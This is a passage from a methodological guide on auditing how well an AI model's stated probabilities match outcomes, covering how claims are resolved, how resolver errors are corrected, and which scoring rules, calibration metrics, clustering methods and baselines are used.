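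An assistant may also revise its confidence. Suppose it says 85%, the traveller asks "Are you sure?", and it drops to 60%. The auditor should score the 60% in the main analysis, because the traveller probably acts on it, and the 85% in a secondary analysis, because it was stated before the user applied any pressure. *Not One Belief* found that pushback alone can lower stated confidence. If the traveller instead reports that the consulate has asked for more documents, the two figures are separate forecasts based on different information. The auditor can score both, but should not treat them as independent.

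### Why asking the model afterwards measures something else

Reopening the conversation to ask the model how sure it was is a poor substitute for making these decisions. The traveller never saw that answer, and there is evidence that it would measure something else.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and then rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". In nearly every test of four non-reasoning models, the confidence rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ratings given in words scored between 0.53 and 0.65 at predicting correctness, and up to 0.26 higher at predicting the choice. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern.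 The rating seems to track how ready the model is to stand by its answer more closely than how likely the answer is to be correct.

It also matters when the model rates its confidence. Before answering, it can estimate only its chance of getting the question right, but afterwards it can judge a specific answer. *CALIBER* (2026) treats these as two different quantities. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ratings given after the answer were usually a little better calibrated than those given before. An audit that used the later ratings could therefore make the assistant look better calibrated than the wording its users read.

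The wording of the answer can change the rating too. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gave five open models answers to rate. The ratings varied with the wording of a correct answer and barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. When a model was given its own answer again, its average confidence changed by no more than 2.2 points. This result is reassuring for repeating the same question, but the original prompt had also asked for a probability, which users rarely do.

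### Scoring numbers and words separately

Numerical claims need no mapping, so they should be scored separately from verbal ones. Pooling the two would hide large differences like those Wang and colleagues found within the same model. On the science questions, GPT-4o had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.18 when it gave probabilities and 0.07 when it chose phrases, which the researchers then converted to their mean probabilities. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 0.24 and 0.06.

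For worded claims, the auditor should repeat the analysis with two or three mappings from words to probabilities, chosen before the outcomes are known. The main mapping should come from a survey of people like the assistant's users, and the second from a published scale. The probabilities the model itself gives for the words can be a third if it uses the words consistently. Suppose the three mappings put "likely" at 65%, 70% and 75%. If half of 300 "likely" claims come true, the assistant is overconfident by at least 15 points on every mapping. If 68% come true, it is 3 points underconfident on the first mapping and 7 points overconfident on the last, and the auditor should report that the result depends on the mapping.

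Discrimination is much less sensitive to the mapping because it depends on the order of the phrases, and people and models largely agree on that order. This advantage disappears when the auditor mixes words with numbers, because "likely" can rank above 72% under one mapping and below it under another.

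## Deciding whether each claim came true

Each claim record now has an event, a deadline and a probability. A resolver, who may be a person or a model, must add the outcome. Often this only takes looking up a date. It is harder when the claim's wording allows two verdicts or when the evidence is missing.

### Rules to set before anyone knows the outcome

Suppose an assistant told a traveller, "The strike will probably disrupt your flight," and the plane left 50 minutes late. A resolver who knows about the delay can argue that it was or wasn't a disruption. The auditor should therefore write the criterion when extracting the claim, for example "the flight is cancelled or leaves at least three hours late".

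Writing the criterion after the outcome is known invites hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that a known outcome was always likely. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, again found that people give an outcome a higher probability when they know it happened. *Complexity in simulation-based education* reports that researchers have found the bias across age groups and cultures, and in fields from medicine to elections. In an audit, the bias can lead the resolver to read the actual outcome into a vague claim and judge that the claim came true.

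The resolver should see the claim and the criterion, but not the stated probability or the name of the assistant. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that showing a model earlier scores compromises its own scoring. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect in the case where they were tried. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled answers as the work of a human, a language model or an unknown author. The labels shifted the models' verdicts, but the models' explanations never mentioned them, so an auditor could not have detected the bias from the explanations. Both studies tested judgments with more room for opinion than a factual question such as when a passport arrived, but hiding this information takes almost no effort.

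The auditor should also rank the sources of evidence in advance. For an interest rate decision, the central bank's announcement would rank above news reports. The prediction market Kalshi similarly names authoritative sources in advance, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026).

Resolvers need to record the date of the evidence, because web pages change. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the US transport department had listed any grants of a certain kind between mid-October and the end of December 2025. Gemini 3 Pro found a "last updated" date within that period on the current page and gave a verdict. Depending on its instructions, Opus 4.5 either recognised that the page could not settle the question or found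 archived copies from the right dates.

Two resolvers should work separately, with a third to settle disagreements. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026), a study of how news articles cite betting odds, had two people label 303 items without seeing a model's labels. When the model labeled a sentence as citing such odds, the first person agreed 98.7% of the time and the second 97.7%. The sample came from items the model had flagged, so it could not show what the model had missed. An auditor should therefore check a sample of "false" verdicts as well as "true" ones.

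Finally, resolvers must be able to answer "cannot be determined". An expert checked 100 of Bosse and colleagues' questions and decided that three had no valid answer. The automated system had caught only one of the three. Claims without a verdict drop out of the score, and the auditor has to correct separately for the resulting selection effect.

### Evidence for each kind of claim

For public events, the criterion should specify which version of a figure counts. A statistics office may report inflation of 3.1% and later revise it to 2.9%, which would reverse the verdict on a forecast of "above 3%". It is also hard to establish that something did not happen, unless it would certainly have made the news. Bosse and colleagues give the example of a US attack on Greenland, where the absence of reports is good evidence. Their Gemini agents gave the wrong answer on whether the US had added at least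 five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, because news searches could not settle the question and the agents needed to search the list itself.

For personal outcomes, the evidence may be a later message in the conversation. A traveller who writes "My passport came yesterday, what should I pack?" has given both the outcome and the date. "You were right!" is weaker evidence because it leaves out what happened. An auditor who sends a follow-up survey should ask "On what date did you receive your passport?" rather than "Was the assistant right?", because the answer to the second question depends on the user's memory of the forecast, which hindsight can distort. The survey need not mention the forecast, since the log already contains it.

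Resolvers should judge statements of fact by what was knowable at the time. This is simple for a museum's opening hours, but harder when a later discovery changes the answer. Suppose an assistant says in May that it is 90% sure a supplement is safe to take with a certain drug. Every study published by then supports this, but a trial in September finds a dangerous interaction. The main score should use the evidence from May, because otherwise the verdict would depend on how long the auditor waited. There is a case for marking the claim false, since 90% leaves room for bad surprises. The auditor should report such reversals separately, because the user was given bad information.

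A model may misjudge what was knowable in May, because models often use later knowledge even when instructed not to, as Liu, Wei and colleagues found in *ExAnte*. The auditor can give the model documents from that time and require it to quote the passage that supports its verdict, but this may not remove the problem entirely.

Test results are the best evidence for judging an agent's statements about its work, if the tests ran on the version of the code the agent delivered. The claim "the bug is fixed" needs more evidence, such as later edits in the log, because the tests may not cover the bug. If a developer reverses the change or fixes the same bug again a week later, the claim was probably false. A rewrite for style isn't evidence either way. The absence of later edits is only weak evidence of success, since perhaps nobody used the code.

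Such records should rank above a model's reading of the transcript. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model that checked the work of agents handling real transactions. The model caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and in one batch it reported no failures.

### How accurate automated resolvers are

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch built one of the most accurate published systems. It wrote 1,499 questions about public events and settled them a few months later. Three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent searched the web separately, and Opus 4.5 decided the 131 questions on which they disagreed. An expert checked 100 questions and found two wrong verdicts, one in each direction, and two questions that should have had no verdict. The researchers estimated the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. *Consistency Checks for Language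 Model Forecasters* (2024) also reported an error rate below 5% for a model with web access.

Checking by hand took 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. At that rate, a thousand claims would take one person about 217 hours, so auditors have a strong reason to automate. But Bosse and colleagues kept only about a tenth of the questions their system drafted, partly by removing those that looked hard to settle. An auditor has to work with whatever an assistant said, and should therefore expect more errors from automated checking.

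Kota's results were worse. Three models each settled 1,189 Kalshi questions using up to ten search results per question, and the best way of combining their votes was right 83.4% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 93% on sports to 58% on companies. Some failures came from poor evidence. For example, one question was whether the S&P 500 would exceed about 6,700 by the start of 2026. It did, but the search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models answered "no" because they found no confirmation. These models are now dated, and an agent that could keep searching might have found the figure.

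When all three models gave the same answer, they were wrong 12% of the time. That rate would be only about 1% if the models, which were each right about 82% of the time, made independent mistakes. The models gave unanimous answers with high average confidence on 47% of the questions, and 97.9% of those answers were right. An auditor could accept such answers automatically and have people judge the rest.

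Kota also let the models read each other's reasoning and reconsider. Accuracy in this version was only 76%. Kota attributes this to models being persuaded by confident but wrong arguments, but the models changed just 88 answers after the discussion, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, so something else must have caused most of the drop. Still, the discussion brought no overall benefit, and separate verdicts are simpler.

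### Grading a podcast and a decade-old forum

In a hobby project, dschnurr (2025) built a system that extracts predictions from *All-In*, a podcast about technology, business and politics, and has a model with web search grade them. As a check, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4.1 both graded the predictions, and they agreed on 89% of the right-or-wrong grades. When they disagreed, Grok was more likely to choose "wrong".

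By the calculation used for Lehner and colleagues' raters, each model would be about 94% accurate, or less if the models share mistakes. Agreement between models is also different from agreement with people. The grader OpenAI used in its fact-checks agreed with people 75% of the time.

In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) had GPT-5.1 grade comments in 930 threads from December 2015 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. This cost about $60, according to Karpathy's *HN Time Capsule* (2025). In a single prompt, he told the model to use the "benefit of hindsight", research what had happened, pick the most prescient and most wrong comments, and grade the users by name. The model therefore identified and interpreted the predictions while looking up their outcomes.

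In the Hacker News discussion of the project, the user LeroyRaz complained that the grades mostly reflected whether the model agreed with a comment. The model gave one comment an A for describing how unforgiving a video game was at the time, which was not a prediction. Another user, karmickoala, found a commenter who had praised Apple's programming language Swift, hoped to see it on more platforms and said it "could" become a serious competitor to JavaScript. The model graded this as a failed forecast. Others defended the project and said its picks for the most prescient comments were sensible. Karpathy agreed that the model was "a little too willing to give out grades" for comments that made no strong prediction, and that it seemed biased because it recognised some of the usernames.

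Some users also objected that the method rewards safe predictions, such as "the sun will rise tomorrow." This objection matters less in a calibration audit, which compares each outcome with the stated probability.

### Partial credit

People who grade by hand also have to decide what to do with predictions that came partly true. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that makes predictions about the coming year, has graded 69 of its own and counts 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. A partial success was right about the direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of a deal. The report publishes a 48% success rate with partial successes counted as misses, and 57% with half credit. The same verdicts give other rates if partial successes are left out or counted as hits:

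| Treatment of partial successes | All 69 predictions | The 10 made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as misses | 48% | 20% |
| Give half credit | 57% | 45% |
| Leave out | 59% | 40% |
| Count as hits | 67% | 70% |

The forecasters grade their own predictions and advise readers to treat the partial grades "with appropriate suspicion". They publish a reason for every grade and never edit the predictions' original wording, so others can regrade them.

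Half credit has a large effect on the Brier score. If an assistant gives 80% to a claim that fails, the squared error is 0.64, but counting the outcome as one half reduces it to 0.09. If the criterion is that the passport arrives before the flight and it arrives a day late, the claim is false, and the near miss doesn't help the traveller. An auditor should use partial credit only in a secondary analysis, as Mandel and Barnes did for ambiguous outcomes.

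Lenient grading can greatly inflate a forecaster's measured accuracy. Luu writes in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that fans of the futurist Ray Kurzweil cite an accuracy of 86%, while a check of the same predictions gives 7%. Claims without a deadline are especially easy to defend. In 2024 the technology critic Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025, but Luu notes that a defender could say the company just hasn't died yet.

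### How resolver errors change the result

Wrong verdicts pulled the observed frequencies towards 50% in Lehner and colleagues' audit. Such errors can make a calibrated assistant look overconfident. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims at 90% and 900 are true. If the resolver errs 5% of the time in each direction, it marks 855 of the true claims and 5 of the false ones as true. The observed rate is then 86%, four points below the stated 90%.

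In general, let *t* be the share of claims that are true, *a* the chance that the resolver marks a true claim as true, and *b* the chance that it marks a false claim as false. The expected share marked true is

*r* = *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *b*).

Solving for *t* gives the correction:

*t* = (*r* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

In the example, this is (0.86 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 90%. The formula comes from medical screening, where it is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that grade other models.

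Mistakes are rarely balanced. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60% to 65% of errors by its three best judges consisted of accepting a wrong answer. In the examples from Kota, the models made the opposite mistake, deciding that an event had not happened because they found no report of it. The table compares two invented resolvers:

| Claims that are true | Marked true if 5% of verdicts are wrong each way | Marked true if the resolver accepts 10% of false claims and rejects 2% of true ones |
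|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 54% |
| 10% | 14% | 19% |

The auditor estimates *a* and *b* from claims that people have resolved carefully by hand, and this adds uncertainty. If the auditor has *n* claims at one confidence level, plus a separate hand-checked sample with *m*₁ true and *m*₀ false claims, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *t*² *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] / (*a* + *b* − 1)².

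With 200 claims at 90% and a hand-checked sample of 180 true and 20 false ones, the correction raises the standard error from 2.5 points to 3.2. That increase is reasonable for removing a four-point bias, although the 200 hand checks would take about 43 hours at 13 minutes each.

### When the correction is unsafe

The correction becomes unstable when the resolver is weak, because the divisor *a* + *b* − 1 gets close to zero. The divisor is exactly zero for a resolver that guesses at random. When it is 0.1, the formula multiplies any chance error in the observed rate by ten.

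Borrowing a judge's error rates from another setting is also unsafe. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with the same error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, so the same rates did not apply to both models.

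Lee and colleagues say the formula still works when the hand-checked sample differs from the rest, provided that the resolver's error rates depend only on whether a claim is true. That is doubtful in an audit, because claims about interest rates are easier to check than claims about visas. Suppose the resolver errs on 2% of the claims made with 90% confidence, but the auditor corrects them using the average error rate of 8% from the whole log. A perfectly calibrated assistant will then look underconfident, because the corrected rate for these claims will be about 96%. The auditor should therefore measure errors on the audited assistant's own claims, separately for each confidence level if there are enough of them.

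Fiedler got better results with a method called PPI++. It starts from the share of claims that people marked true in the hand-checked sample, then adjusts that share by part of the difference between the model's average verdict on all the claims and its average on the hand-checked ones. If the model judges the claims poorly, the adjustment shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies on the human verdicts. In the biology comparison, PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

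No formula helps much when the resolver reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* points out that if a judge misses most failures, a reported failure rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate. Only independent checks by people can set such a limit.

### False beliefs shared with the assistant

Random mistakes tend to make a calibrated assistant look overconfident, but mistakes the resolver shares with the assistant can hide overconfidence. Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims at 90% and only 80 are true. If the resolver uses the same model and accepts 10 of the 20 false claims, it will mark 90 as true, and the assistant will look perfectly calibrated.

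*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each model judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider. Each judge also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it could not recognise correct answers to questions it got wrong.

Using a resolver from another company may therefore help, but an auditor shouldn't rely on it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Adding more judges doesn't help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, we would expect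 fewer than one such item.

Requiring the resolver to quote a source for each verdict makes it harder for a model to rely on a false belief. People should also check a random sample of all verdicts, including unanimous ones, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss cases like those 51.

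## Computing calibration and accuracy

Once the resolvers have finished, each claim comes down to two numbers: the stated probability and an outcome of 1 or 0. This invented set of 400 claims is enough to show most of the arithmetic:

| Stated probability | Claims | Came true | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 70% | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The assistant is overconfident by 10 points at 90% and by 5 points at 70%, and its 50% claims are calibrated. Altogether 275 claims came true, so the base rate (the share of all claims that came true) is 68.75%.

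### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule gives each claim a penalty that depends on its probability and its outcome. For *N* claims, where *pᵢ* is the probability of claim *i* and *yᵢ* is its outcome, the two most common rules are:

- Brier score: (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²
- Logarithmic score: −(1/*N*) Σᵢ [*yᵢ* ln *pᵢ* + (1 − *yᵢ*) ln(1 − *pᵢ*)]

A claim made at 90% adds 0.01 to the Brier total if true and 0.81 if false, and the 200 claims at 90% add 34 in all. The 70% claims add 23 and the 50% claims add 25. The total is 82, and dividing by the 400 claims gives a Brier score of 0.205. The logarithmic score is 0.609. Answering 50% to everything would have given a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.693.

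Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster who believes an event has probability *q* can't lower their expected penalty by stating any other probability. A rule is strictly proper if every other answer raises the expected penalty. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. John McCarthy stated the general idea clearly in 1956.

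Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, prove in two lines that the Brier score is strictly proper. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²
= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster has no influence over *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

Some plausible rules fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between probability and outcome, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. Counting how often the assistant was on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper, because it scores 55% and 95% the same.

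Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. If 95% of a group of claims come true, an assistant that gives each claim a probability of 99.9% gets a Brier score of 0.050, and one that gives 85% gets 0.058, so the first ranks higher. Their logarithmic scores are 0.35 and 0.25, so the second ranks higher under that rule, which penalises false near-certainty much more heavily.

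That severity is a problem for flat assertions, which an audit counts as 100%, because a single false one makes the logarithmic score infinite. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing forecasting agents, avoids this by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. But the score then depends partly on the auditor's choice of floor. If 5% of flat assertions are false, the average penalty across all of them is 0.35 with a floor of 0.001 and 0.46 with a floor of 0.0001. A resolver's mistake about a near-certain claim also adds a far larger penalty to the logarithmic score than to the Brier score. The Brier score is the better main score because its penalty never exceeds 1. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration. An auditor could follow that advice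 and leave flat assertions out of the logarithmic score.

### What the Brier score is made of

A Brier score of 0.205 doesn't show whether the assistant was badly calibrated or the claims were simply hard to predict. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate the two. The auditor groups the claims by stated probability. If group *k* has *nₖ* claims at probability *pₖ*, of which a share *oₖ* came true, and the base rate is *o*, then

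Brier score = *o*(1 − *o*) − (1/*N*) Σₖ *nₖ*(*oₖ* − *o*)² + (1/*N*) Σₖ *nₖ*(*pₖ* − *oₖ*)².

For the example, apart from rounding, this is

0.205 = 0.2148 (uncertainty) − 0.0155 (discrimination term) + 0.0056 (calibration term).

Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. It is the score the assistant would have got by stating the base rate, 68.75%, for every claim, and it is highest when half the claims come true. The discrimination term, which most papers call "resolution", measures how far the groups' observed frequencies lie from the base rate. Raising it requires better information about individual claims. The calibration term is the amount added to the score by stating the wrong probabilities, and a developer could remove it without giving the assistant better information. Perfect recalibration would have meant saying 80% instead of 90% and 65% instead of 70%, which would have lowered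 the score only from 0.205 to 0.199.

The parts of a Brier score can move in opposite directions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested Claude Opus on prediction-market questions settled before and after its training data ended. Its Brier score was better on the later questions, 0.193 against 0.207. But the discrimination term fell from 0.048 to 0.034, so the model was worse at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. The score improved because calibration was better and because the later outcomes were less evenly split, which made them easier to predict. An auditor comparing two quarters by Brier score alone could mistakenly report progress when discrimination had worsened.

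The calibration term is just as misleading alone. A model that stated 68.75% for every claim would be as uninformative as the one that always said 70%, but its calibration term would be zero, which is better than the assistant's 0.0056. Its full Brier score, 0.2148, is worse than the assistant's. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster is worse calibrated, since 20% of the favourites won rather than 10%, but is clearly more useful and has the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099). A developer judged only on calibration could improve the result by making the assistant vaguer.

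Murphy's formula is exact only if all the claims in a group have the same stated probability. This works for numerical claims, because assistants tend to use round numbers. It works less well for worded claims if a model has scored each sentence separately and produced values such as 71.3% and 71.8%. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that when every probability is different, each claim forms its own group and the formula becomes useless, because the calibration term equals the whole Brier score. Sorting the claims into wider bins avoids this, but the three terms then add up to the score of the rounded probabilities, not the original ones.

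### Why binned calibration error is too high in small samples

Many studies report expected calibration error (ECE) instead of Murphy's calibration term. When each claim has a single stated probability, the formula is:

ECE = Σ_b (*n_b*/*N*) × |average stated probability in bin *b* − observed frequency in bin *b*|.

In the example, this is half of 10 points plus a quarter of 5 points, or 6.25 points. The result is easy to explain, but chance pushes it upwards because observed frequencies rarely match the stated probabilities exactly, and the formula counts every gap as an error, in either direction. A perfectly calibrated assistant that made these 400 claims would get an ECE of nearly 3 points on average. If it made only 40 claims in the same proportions, it would average more than 8, which is worse than the overconfident assistant's result on all 400.

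In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 predictions and 15 bins of equal width each time. The measured error was consistently large, although the true error was zero. They found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that bins with equal numbers of predictions reduce it. According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), the bias can differ between models, so it may not cancel out when an auditor compares two assistants.

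One correction is to subtract the error expected from chance. For the squared version, the auditor subtracts *oₖ*(1 − *oₖ*)/(*nₖ* − 1) from each group's squared gap, which lowers the calibration term in the example from 0.0056 to 0.0040. The corrected figure can be slightly negative for a well-calibrated assistant, but it is still the better basis for a test, because tests using the uncorrected figure reject well-calibrated models too often, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025).

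Bins can also hide errors. If claims at 82% come true 88% of the time and an equal number at 88% come true 82% of the time, a bin from 80% to 90% shows no gap.

The choice of bins also affects the reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. A perfectly calibrated assistant's points lie along the diagonal. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted the same rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different diagrams.

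Their alternative, called CORP, sets the bins from the data. It uses isotonic regression, which assumes that claims with higher stated probabilities come true at least as often as claims with lower ones. The method starts with the observed frequency at each stated probability, from lowest to highest. Wherever a frequency is lower than the one before it, the method merges the two groups and gives both their combined frequency, repeating until the frequencies never fall. In the example they already rise, from 50% to 65% to 80%, so nothing changes. If only 45 of the 70% claims had come true, CORP would merge them with the 50% claims and plot both groups at 47.5%.

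CORP also splits the score into its own version of Murphy's three parts. The calibration term is the assistant's score minus the score it would have had with the CORP frequencies in place of its stated probabilities. The three parts always add up exactly to the assistant's score, and they match Murphy's formula whenever the observed frequencies already rise with the stated probabilities. The calibration term can't be negative, so chance still pushes it above zero in small samples.

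Dimitriadis and colleagues shade a band around the diagonal that would contain 90% of the curves from a calibrated forecaster, to show how much deviation chance could explain. An auditor should also plot the raw frequencies, because merging would conceal a real reversal, such as an assistant whose "very likely" claims come true less often than its "likely" ones. The band is calculated as if claims were independent, but claims in usage logs are far from independent.

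### Thousands of questions about one election

In the week before an election, thousands of people may ask an assistant who will win. If it tells them all that the same candidate has a 90% chance, a single election result determines the score of every one of those claims.

In the earlier example, 80% of the 200 claims made at 90% came true. If the claims are independent, the standard error of that 80% is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, and chance can't plausibly explain the gap from 90%. But if the claims concern only 20 events, with ten claims about each that all share its outcome, the auditor really has 16 successes in 20 tries. The standard error is then √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or 8.9 points, and a perfectly calibrated assistant would do this badly or worse about 13% of the time. In that case, the same observed frequency is only weak evidence of overconfidence.

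Claims about the same event usually overlap without being identical. One user asks who will win an election, another about turnout, and a third about a single district. If each event has *m* claims and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. Even a small correlation matters when *m* is large. With ρ at 0.05, 10,000 claims spread evenly across ten events carry about as much information as 196 independent claims.

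Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for a standard error that allows for such groups, or clusters. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, it was three times the ordinary one. For an audit that reports several statistics at once, the cluster bootstrap is more convenient:

1. Group all the claims by event, whatever probability the assistant stated.
2. Draw as many events as the data set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
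3. Keep every claim about each drawn event, and recompute the Brier score, its three parts and the observed frequencies.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For the 20 events, the bootstrap gives an interval of roughly 60% to 95% around the observed 80%. Treating the claims as independent would have given 74% to 86%, which wrongly excludes 90%.

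The bootstrap becomes unreliable when there are few events. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested it on maths problems generated from templates. The bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. With a single event, every draw is the same, so the interval has no width. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from separate data and widening the ordinary interval to match. An auditor could estimate ρ from an earlier quarter's claims.

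The auditor also has to decide what counts as one event. Paleka and colleagues note that the 2024 US presidential election affected many other questions, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments. A forecaster who had assumed the right winner would have looked good on all of them. The auditor should define the clusters before the outcomes are known, then repeat the analysis with broader ones, such as all claims about one country's politics. If the interval widens a lot, the original clusters were too narrow. But data from one period can't show how the assistant would have scored if the election had gone the other way, so a firm conclusion needs several periods.

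### Weighting by claim, user, event or stakes

When many claims are about the same event, the evaluator must also decide whether to average over claims or over events. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims at 90%. Of these, 900 are about one election and come true, and the other 100 are about 100 separate events, of which 75 happen. The assistant looks underconfident if every claim counts equally, because 97.5% came true, but badly overconfident if every event counts equally, because the figure is then about 75%.

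Weighting by claim describes what users read, and it suits a developer who wants to know how often people received misleading numbers. Weighting by event is better for judging the assistant's forecasting in general. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) similarly averages scores within each question before averaging across questions. A good audit would publish both results, since a large difference between them shows that a few popular events dominate the log.

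Giving each user equal total weight keeps heavy users from dominating the results. If privacy rules require the auditor to remove the link between claims and users, the extractor can first store a weight with each claim, such as one fifth for each claim from a user who contributed five.

Weighting by stakes is the hardest to do objectively, since someone must decide how much worse a misleading answer about a tumour is than one about a football match. Sometimes the weight can be derived from the decision the user faces. If rebooking a flight costs €100 and missing it costs €500, a traveller should rebook when the chance of the passport arriving in time is below 80%. An assistant that says 85% when the true chance is 70% leads the traveller to the wrong choice, but saying 65% when the true chance is 50% does no harm, because the traveller should rebook either way. A score that counts only errors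 that cross such a threshold is still proper, and Dimitriadis and colleagues note that every proper scoring rule is a mixture of scores like this. The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight. An auditor who knows the typical consequences of errors on a topic can give more weight to the thresholds that matter there, but should fix those weights before seeing the outcomes.

### Breaking the result down by topic and horizon

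An overall figure can look good because errors in different topics cancel out. If 70 of 100 health claims and 90 of 100 sports claims given an 80% probability come true, the assistant appears perfectly calibrated at 80%, and people asking about their health can't tell from that figure that it is overconfident there. The mix of topics also affects the average. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored models on 1,367 events from a prediction market, 76% of which were about sports.

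Raw Brier scores, where lower is better, are a poor way to compare topics because rare events are easy to score well on. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate scores 0.0475 when 5% of events happen and 0.25 when half do. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about rare events and 50 about events that happen half the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only knows the base rate for the others scores 0.125. A forecaster who only knows the base rate for the rare events but scores 0.15 on the others averages about 0.10, and looks better. Publishing uncertainty, discrimination and calibration for each topic avoids this problem.

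The auditor should also score claims separately by forecast horizon, perhaps in bands of under a week, a week to three months, and longer. Forecasts for next year should discriminate less well than forecasts for tomorrow, because less is known, but they can be just as well calibrated. Recent long-range claims will not have outcomes yet, which creates a selection effect that needs its own correction.

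Small groups limit these analyses. Li and colleagues found larger differences between topics than between Claude models, but their geopolitics category had only 34 questions after the cutoff. Also, if an auditor checks 20 independent topics with 95% intervals, an average of one will look miscalibrated by chance, so the topics should be few and chosen in advance.

### Baselines

Whether 0.205 is a good score depends on the baseline. It is an 18% improvement on the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but less than a 5% improvement on the 0.2148 from always stating the base rate.

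The base rate is the minimum standard, because a forecaster can state it without reading the question. Using the base rate from the audit itself is slightly unfair to the assistant, since nobody knew that 68.75% of the claims would come true until the audit was over. The frequency from an earlier period is fairer. A separate base rate for each topic, such as the usual share of visas that arrive on time, is a more demanding test.

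For public events, a prediction market's price at the time of the assistant's claim is a much harder baseline to beat. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the market's. If the market stood at 60%, the assistant said 80% and the event happened, the difference is 0.16 − 0.04, or 0.12 in the assistant's favour. The uncertainty term cancels out because both forecast the same events, so any lead must come from better discrimination or calibration. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a true lead of 0.02 takes about 350 settled forecasts.

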